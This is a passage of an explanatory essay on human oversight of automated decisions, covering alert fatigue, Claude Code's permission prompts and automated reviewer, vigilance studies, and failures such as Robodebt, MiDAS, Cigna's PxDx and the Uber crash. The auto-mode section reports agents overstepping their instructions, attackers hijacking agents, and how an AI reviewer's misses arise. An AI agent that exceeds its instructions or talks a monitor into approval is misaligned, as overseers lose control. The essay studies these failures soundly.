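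It is much less clear whether the alerts protect patients overall. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that 8 of 13 randomised trials reported better prescribing, but 10 of the 13 didn't report patient outcomes. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, pooled eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts changed prescribing modestly and did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit.

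Two Australian hospitals introduced electronic records with drug interaction alerts, and three introduced them without alerts. Baysari, Li and colleagues, in *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 (about 5 in 1,000) harmed a patient. The alerts made no significant difference to harm or to the interactions that pharmacists considered clinically relevant. For opioids, Young, Baysari and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm*, found that alerts reduced the number of patients with any potential interaction but not the number with a clinically relevant one. Doctors seem to have avoided mainly combinations that were not clinically relevant.

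### What happened when hospitals removed alerts

If alert fatigue is the problem, removing the least useful alerts should make doctors take the rest more seriously. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes an urban medical centre that stopped showing drug interaction alerts below the "severe" level. The share of orders that triggered a medication alert of any kind fell from 25.6 to 16.0 percent, and the acceptance rate rose from 5.3 to 7.4 percent.

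This is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing alerts that people nearly always override raises the acceptance rate even if nobody pays more attention. Based on the published figures, the number of accepted alerts fell from roughly 3,300 to 2,900 in five months.

Looking only at alerts that stayed the same is more informative. When a Boston hospital switched off its least severe drug interaction alerts, acceptance of the most severe ones rose from 9.1 to 12.7 percent. Fatigue was probably a factor, but doctors still overrode about seven in eight of the most severe alerts after the change. Acceptance had dropped sharply earlier, even for identical pairs of drugs, when the hospital moved to software that didn't show alerts until doctors were signing their orders and let them dismiss a whole batch with one click.

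The best evidence for reducing alerts is a randomised trial in nine Dutch ICUs. Limiting alerts to drug combinations that were high-risk for intensive care patients reduced the use of those combinations by 12 percent. Baysari told Australian Pharmacist, in *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, that her team had a lot of trouble finding hospitals willing to leave the alerts off, because everyone assumed they worked.

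### Agents that ask permission

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands and changing files on the user's computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user before taking such steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 percent. By contrast, users rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

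Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The contrast with plans is more informative, because users who reject a plan have evidently read it, even if they may simply want the work done differently. A prompt about a single command mostly gives the user something trivial to monitor, whereas a plan gives them something to change.

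Experienced users also ask for fewer prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, this rose to over 40 percent among the most experienced users, who also interrupted the agent more often (about 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for new users). Perhaps they had learned to watch the work and step in when it went wrong. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it, which would leave more trusting people in the experienced group.

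An experiment in Anthropic's later article provides stronger evidence about attention. The company hired 1,053 testers to work on programming tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

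Fatigue within a session explains only part of the failure, because five in six testers approved the command even when it appeared near the start. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and developers working on real systems might be more careful. Anthropic also does not say whether the command's timing was random, so the testers who saw it late may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

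### An automated reviewer in place of prompts

Auto mode, which Anthropic began making the default for many subscribers in August 2026, hands most approvals to software. It lets the agent read files and make edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo. A language model checks all other actions. It first decides quickly whether to allow or block an action, and if it decides to block, it reasons through the case again. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

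Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

Because there were so few harmful cases, the full system's true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The company calls the reviewer a poor substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

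The reviewer missed 11 percent of the testers' dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 of the 116 that it had let through. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. By contrast, BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test on deliberately ambiguous tasks in which auto mode missed 81 percent of harmful actions and blocked 19.8 percent of harmless ones. A single miss rate for such a reviewer is hard to interpret without a description of the cases tested.

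Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

A comparison involving OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, better isolates the effect of a reviewer. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested how often attackers could hijack an agent. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.0 percent of the time without an automated reviewer and 5.8 percent of the time with one. Against Anthropic's models, only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded with the reviewer off and none succeeded in auto mode, so the lack of successful attacks mostly reflects the models.

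### Why people miss rare errors

Automation bias can lead even alert people to accept a system's errors. The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions after ten correct ones showed this bias within 50 mammograms.

Loss of vigilance takes longer to develop. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour. Monitoring is harder still when people have another job to do. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engines. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. Someone using a programming agent is in much the same position as the constant-reliability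 group, with a project to finish and an assistant that is nearly always right.

Apart from any effect of tiredness, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers who searched cluttered images for tools missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find a target stop each search sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

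Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a clinic's normal workload over nine months, and radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 images as one set, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. In the galaxy-sorting experiment, an uneven mix instead reduced accuracy on the common type, so the effect may depend on the task and on what people expect.

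### A thousand requests

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 5 are harmful, which is about the rate at which potential drug interactions hurt patients in the Australian hospitals. An attentive reviewer who catches 80 percent of the harmful requests lets 1 through on average. If fatigue lowers her catch rate to 30 percent, she lets 3.5 through.

Her approval rate barely changes. If she never refuses a harmless request, she approves 99.6 percent of requests when attentive and 99.85 percent when fatigued. A manager who watched that rate would be very unlikely to notice that her misses had more than tripled.

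An automated filter could reduce the number of requests she sees. If it had the same error rates as Anthropic's quick check, it would send her about 89 requests, of which 4 or 5 would be harmful.

| Arrangement | Requests a person sees | Harmful requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive person reviews everything | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Fatigued person reviews everything | 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Quick check, then attentive person | 89 | 1.3 |
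| Quick check, then fatigued person | 89 | 3.6 |
| Full automated reviewer alone | 0 | 0.9 |

The filter misses a few harmful requests, so it improves safety only if the person checks each of the 89 requests more carefully than they would check each of 1,000. That is plausible, because about 1 in 19 requests is now harmful instead of 1 in 200, and the search experiments suggest that people miss fewer targets when targets are less rare. The gain may be small, though, since halving the interaction alerts at the Boston hospital raised attention only slightly.

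The 80 and 30 percent are also assumptions. Anthropic's testers, at 13.6 percent, would have let through more than 4 of the 5.

### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agent designs require people to supervise under conditions that make supervision fail. The user has to pursue her own goal while judging each step as an expert would, and the agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than she can read them. The researchers write that "oversight degrades the overseer" because the user, as she does less of the work herself, loses the skill she would need to spot a mistake.

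They also describe a feedback loop that can arise when developers train agents on users' approvals or judge agents by them. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training can reward more of that output, which tired users are then more likely to approve.

To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. The distinction is fair, but the evidence for lasting damage to skills comes largely from other kinds of automation, early studies and users' own reports. They infer that the loop through training is possible, but no one has measured it in a deployed agent.

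A better reply is that the prompts are at fault, and that fewer, better-chosen ones may protect people more. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since their remedies include letting agents act alone within set limits and grouping related changes for review. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests this. But a designer who removes prompts has to predict which ones matter, and no one will be asked to review a harmful action of a kind nobody foresaw.

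### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Matching review to the level of risk has the most support, though much of the evidence comes from systems that also make high-risk warnings more forceful. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted prescription alerts into three levels. The system intercepted 97 percent of prescriptions at the mandatory level, 54 percent at the warning level and 1 percent at the reminder level. These figures don't show that doctors read more carefully, because the higher levels probably contained clearer mistakes and a mandatory alert is hard to ignore.

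In the benefits office, the case for review by risk is partly financial. If staff also had to approve the model's 8,000 confident decisions, of which 240 are wrong, proper reviews at $10 each would cost $80,000 and save only $38,400, even if reviewers caught 80 percent of the errors. Quick approvals might cost $1 each, or $8,000 in total, but they would save only about $6,500 if staff caught no larger a share of errors than Anthropic's testers did. Random audits of the confident claims would be a better use of staff time. Any organisation that has one person sign off decisions in bulk, as some insurers have done with denials, faces the same financial temptation.

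The Dutch trial supports limiting volume by reducing the number of alerts. The evidence for limiting how long a person reviews, such as through breaks and rotation, is mostly indirect. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more than those who got fewer than 10. But busy shifts are tiring in other ways, and the nurses were rating themselves.

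Planted test cases are the best way to find out whether review is working. With 20 planted errors, an attentive reviewer from the example would catch about 16 and a fatigued one about 6, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Airports already do this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planting may also improve attention, because it makes targets less rare. In later experiments by Wolfe's group, short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses in the rare-target searches that followed. Planting adds to reviewers' work, since raising the harmful share from 0.5 to 5 percent takes about 47 planted cases per 1,000 requests. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend planted errors, also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results against the reviewers.

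People copy a system's answer less when they must make their own judgement before seeing it, but their decisions don't reliably improve. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people accepted wrong advice less often with designs of this sort than with explanations, and that they disliked the most effective designs. In a 2022 experiment, veterinary radiologists who recorded their own reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Forcing people to stop and think has a similar limit. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors had to contact a pharmacist for a password before they could override an alert. They still overrode 65 percent of the alerts after hearing the reasons against doing so.

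Judging a case before seeing the system's output suits the benefits office's 2,000 uncertain claims, because an adjudicator can read the file without the score. A user can't do this with an agent's commands, because she has nothing to judge until the agent proposes one. But before the work starts, while she is still fresh and has only one decision to make, she can choose which files and systems the agent may access.

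## Public inquiries into systems that failed

Investigators examine few careless approvals. But some failures have harmed so many people, or drawn so much attention, that commissions, auditors, journalists and courts obtained the internal records. These records show in more detail than experiments do how a fault arose and why nobody stopped it.

### Robodebt and the averaged year

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in mid-2015, was a rule-based system for recovering overpaid benefits. It compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply better evidence, the program spread the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, the program calculated the "debt" from the difference between this average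 and the income people had reported.

Averaging fails because entitlement depends on income in each fortnight. Take a student who receives benefits from July to December, graduates, and works from January until the Australian tax year ends in June. Suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150. (These figures are invented.)

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
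|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $0 | $2,000 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | none claimed |
| Benefit due on actual income | $600 | none claimed |
| Benefit due on averaged income | $175 | none claimed |

The $175 is 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150). The program therefore records an overpayment of $425 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,525, although she owes nothing.

Someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight and told the agency she earned nothing would have the same annual total, and she really would owe the money. No formula can distinguish these two people using annual income alone, so somebody has to find out when each of them earned it. Before the scheme, staff usually did this by asking the recipient or the employer. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove when they had earned their income, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

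In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who analysed the data for the later Royal Commission, points out that students were especially exposed to errors from averaging because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. He had warned about averaging in 2017, when he could hardly believe the government was doing it.

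The formula was simple enough for an outsider to find the flaw, but its readability did little to help people who received a debt notice and didn't know that the agency had averaged their income. The rule also misstated the law. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) notes that the scheme did not comply with the Social Security Act's provisions for calculating income.

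People did examine individual cases when recipients appealed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes many first-tier tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. But the department did not take these cases to the higher tier, which publishes its decisions, so each ruling corrected only one person's debt and averaging continued.

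Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the summary of the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government still kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. The federal court found the method unlawful that year, SBS reports.

By then the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. Commissioner Catherine Holmes later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", a phrase that Morrison's successor quoted (Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she had expected to find out how such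 an unreliable method came into use, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

Individual officials were held accountable for it much later. In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred some people for further investigation, and in 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct. Holmes had advised against a compensation scheme because it would be too complex, but in 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million to settle a further legal claim.

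### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to automate accusations of fraud. The system flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Court papers from a later lawsuit describe an error much like Robodebt's, in which the program could spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter. When records conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire with preset answers, often through an online account the person no longer checked, and it could treat a failure to reply as fraud.

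Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two records doesn't show intent. The claimant may have misread a question, or the employer may have reported the wrong dates. A caseworker could have asked them, but nobody had to check before the agency imposed penalties, took money from wages and seized tax refunds.

The accused often couldn't tell what they had supposedly done. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state's Auditor General concluded the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them. Claimants' complaints, lawsuits and local news reports had already drawn attention to the system, and in autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings.

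In late 2016 the agency and the US Department of Labor re-examined 22,427 of the flagged cases. They found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Some of these claimants may still have received too much money by mistake.

The Associated Press (2017) reported that the 93 percent covered cases in which the computer system had made the determination. The error rate was lower, but still too high for any process, in a later group of about 28,000 cases. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff reportedly had some part in many of the later cases, which may have prevented some false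 accusations, but the two groups could also have differed in other ways.

The final review covered more than 62,000 people who had not appealed and reversed about 44,000 findings (WKAR, 2017). Without it, most of the false findings would probably have stood. A month earlier, the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people. It refunded more than $20.8 million, and the governor appointed new leaders for the agency, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In 2022 the state agreed to a further $20 million settlement.

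### The Dutch childcare-benefits case

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a trained model to score applications for childcare benefit by risk. Unlike Michigan's agency, it had officials review the applications with the highest scores, but nobody told them why the model had scored a particular family highly. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

The officials could ask parents for documents and decide the claim, so they had formal authority over the result. But an official who doesn't know why a file was selected can't tell whether the score reflects a suspicious invoice or a foreign passport, so she has no way to check the model. She may also treat the selection itself as evidence against the parents.

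Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and most of that harm came from the law and how officials applied it. If a family received €10,000 but could not prove that it had paid €200 of its own share of the childcare costs, the authority often demanded the whole €10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also classed many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which meant they could not repay in instalments. In the best-known group of cases, officials rather than the risk model chose to target one childminding agency, and a fraud team stopped payments to hundreds of families who used it.

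If the authority had selected applications at random, different families would have faced the same ruinous demands. If the law had let it recover only the disputed €200, the model would still have discriminated, but most selected families would have faced only some paperwork and a small repayment. The model therefore influenced which families were scrutinised, while the law and the officials largely determined the consequences. It is unclear how many of the ruined families the model first brought to officials' attention.

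Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament spent years bringing the case to light, and the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined it. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021. That month, prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

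### Doctors who signed denials in bulk

The American health insurer Cigna had doctors sign each denial, but reporters found that the doctors had hardly looked at the claims. Cigna's rule-based system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), uses a list that matches tests and treatments with the diagnoses that justify them. The software pays a claim automatically if the codes on the bill match, and otherwise sends it to a company doctor, called a medical director, for denial.

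ProPublica reported in March 2023, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 of them. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials, and other former employees said the doctors never saw patients' records. Monthly scorecards showed how many cases each doctor had cleared.

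Patients could see even less of the process. Cigna told Nick van Terheyden, a physician, in a letter that his $350 vitamin D test was not medically necessary, although the test had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided that it had been justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The company expected only about 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

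In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, The Cigna Group replies that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures, pays 94 percent of the claims automatically, and reviews them only after treatment, so nobody goes without care. A physician can also resubmit a denied claim with a different code. Cigna adds that the software only matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI. A program that pays or refers claims according to a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though it isn't a trained model.

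If the 300,000 denials were the other 6 percent, the system handled about five million claims in those two months. Paying most of them quickly is a benefit, but the complaint is that no doctor considered the denials. The reporting also doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the system, said it cheaply identified claims the company had a right to deny, but nobody appears to have re-examined a large sample of the denials, as Michigan's agency did with its own cases.

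A later ProPublica article describes a congressional committee's concern that about 80 percent of appealed denials under Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned. Those were refusals to approve treatment in advance, which is a different process, and people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

Cost explains much of the arrangement. Former executives said that processing a denial properly could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. Before PxDx, Cigna often paid such claims without looking at them. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated it would deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Reviewing each claim properly would have used up the savings. The insurer could have kept paying, or denied claims openly by rule if the law and its contracts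 allowed that, but it relied on a doctor's signature instead.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's argument that a medical director makes the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed, but dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. A ruling at this stage doesn't decide who is right, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) points out.

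Even people who sued over Cigna's PxDx system could not reliably tell whether it had processed their bills. Three of the six original plaintiffs could not pursue the surviving legal claims because Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled their bills, and they had no evidence to the contrary.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, and the dispute remains unresolved. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers say that medical directors reviewed the codes, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and two plaintiffs remained. Later that month, the parties reported in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The trial date is 30 November 2027,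 and a similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

### The operator in Uber's test car

Unlike Cigna's doctors, who could in principle take as long as they liked over a claim, the operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had only seconds to react. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

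The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar first detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Laser sensors detect her, and the system classifies her as an unknown object |
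| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
| 1.5 | She is partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, the car begins to slow, and the operator gets her first warning |
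| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel |

Whenever the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would continue across the road. Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the system checked the hazard but neither braked nor alerted the operator. If hard braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent a collision altogether, the car was supposed only to slow gently and sound an alert.

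At 44 miles an hour, the car covered about 20 metres a second. With the braking force police thought possible on that road, it needed about 22 metres to stop. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have travelled another 30 metres first. To stop in time, she would have needed to notice the pedestrian about 2.6 seconds before impact, but the warning came when the car was less than 4 metres away.

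The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The actual operator had been looking down for about five of the six seconds before the crash, towards a phone streaming a television show.

The operator could have braked or steered at any point, but the car didn't alert her that it was tracking something it couldn't identify. Uber had also set the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, and it had cut the crew from two operators to one. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked whether they were watching the road.

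The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of protection against complacency as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and the Volvo's safety systems, and changed its software to keep an object's history when the object was reclassified.

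Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on her, which makes her an example of a "moral crumple zone", critics' term for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine. However, Uber settled with the victim's family within two weeks of the crash.

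### Five kinds of failure

Chiodo and colleagues sort the causes of such failures into five categories, which they drew from ethics consultations with start-ups and then compared with published research. The Uber crash had causes in all five categories.

| Category | Causes of the Uber crash |
|---|---|
| Machine | The system never recognised a pedestrian and kept discarding her movement history |
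| Workflow | One operator had a long, monotonous task with little supervision, and emergencies depended on her |
| Interface | The operator got no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Person | The operator was looking towards her phone |
| Outside pressure | Arizona did little to oversee testing on public roads |

Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures somewhat differently. They put the late warning under workflow, though it fits just as well under interface. They list fatigue among the operator's problems, but the NTSB ruled it out. They also count the failure to hold Uber legally accountable afterwards as an outside pressure, but that may encourage future crashes and can't have caused this one.

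The categories are most useful for looking beyond the last person who acted. If Cigna's doctors had about a second per claim and no patient file, concentrating harder would have achieved little, because those are workflow and interface problems. The Dutch officials had a similar interface problem, since they could see what the model had selected but not why.

Robodebt fits the scheme less neatly. The program calculated averages exactly as its designers intended, so the "machine" failed only because people had given it a bad rule. The more important failures were political pressure to save billions of dollars and a workflow that removed staff's enquiries. A better interface might have helped recipients challenge their debts sooner, but it would not have made the debts lawful.

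### Successful rescues leave few records

Inquiries follow disasters, so they are a poor guide to how often people or systems fail. Suppose test-car operators face 100 dangerous moments and prevent a crash in 95 of them. Investigators will examine five crashes, and the operator will have failed in every one. If operators had prevented only 50 crashes, investigators would examine 50, and the operator would again have failed in every one. Investigators therefore can't tell from the crashes alone whether operators are a very good safeguard or a poor one.

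Uber's test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. In one, the safety driver took control to avoid a head-on collision, and the car hit something else. If the driver had avoided both, the event might not have been counted, so the total may leave out successful interventions by safety drivers.

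The same problem affects judgements about written rules, because commissions don't investigate programs that have paid pensions correctly for twenty years. Robodebt and MiDAS show that simple rules can do severe damage when nobody has to examine individual cases, but not that they usually do. Michigan's review is stronger evidence than most because the agency re-examined thousands of cases, including many in which nobody had complained, but its 93 percent error rate covers only one badly designed system over about two years.

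Hindsight also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Investigators know which warnings turned out to be right, but the people who received them may have received many others that turned out to be wrong. Whiteford's objection to averaging was plainly correct at the time, but a manager's failure to act on an ambiguous complaint can look worse afterwards than it was.

Aviation partly solves the problem by collecting reports of near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others, so researchers can study mistakes that somebody caught in time. Few organisations that use automated decisions have anything comparable. A rare exception arose by accident in Allegheny County, where faulty risk scores left a record of workers overriding them.

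## Who is held responsible: law, court rulings and studies of blame

Even a full record of a failure doesn't show who should be held responsible for it. Being responsible for a decision can mean explaining it, correcting it or paying for the harm, and these duties may fall to different people.

Suppose the benefits office wrongly denies the care worker's claim. If written rules produced the denial, a clerk can explain it by pointing to the condition the claim failed, but only someone with authority over the rules can fix the fault for everyone else it affects. If a model decided alone, the office has to answer for the denial, but only the contractor that built the model may be able to explain it. If a caseworker decided with a model's help, she can give her reasons and reverse the decision, but she usually can't change the model.

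The office will normally pay in all three cases, because software has no money and employers are generally liable for mistakes their staff make at work. Punishment follows a different pattern. Prosecutors charged the operator of Uber's test car but not the company. The Australian government agreed to repay Robodebt's victims years before anyone found that individual officials had breached their code of conduct.

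Most of the law on automated decisions is about explaining and correcting them. Much of it applies only when no person took a real part in the decision, so legislators and courts have had to define what counts as taking a real part.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. It must then at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

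Rule-based systems can fall within Article 22, which does not mention AI or learning. A program that refuses loans by fixed rules processes personal data automatically, just as a trained model does.

The leading ruling, *Case C‑634/21* (2023) of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), it was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

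The judges held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. They read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and the German court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The CJEU therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

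The judges were worried that the woman would have a right to an explanation of her score but no way to get one. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Chiodo and colleagues interpret the case as a ruling against token human involvement. On their reading, the bank was supposed to make a real choice at the end, but deferred so completely to the score that the arrangement reverted to trivial monitoring. They argue that SCHUFA could have avoided the problem if its system had requested input from the bank during the calculation, such as what to use in place of a missing credit history. Their reading goes further than the judgment, which concerns the influence of the score and doesn't examine what any bank employee did. The court also did not find that SCHUFA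 had broken the law, because the German court still had to decide whether German legislation authorised the scoring. And a bank could respond to such requests by fixed policy as easily as it applies a single cut-off, a possibility Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge.

The ruling leaves offices to work out how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". A high rate of agreement between caseworkers and a model is poor evidence of reliance. If a model and a caseworker are each right on 97 percent of easy claims and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 94 percent of them even if the caseworker never sees the model's answer. Giving caseworkers the same file with different scores would be a much better test. It is also uncertain how far the ruling extends to an agency that uses its own scores. Such an agency has all the information, so the gap that worried the court doesn't arise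 in the same way.

### A refusal over €10 a month

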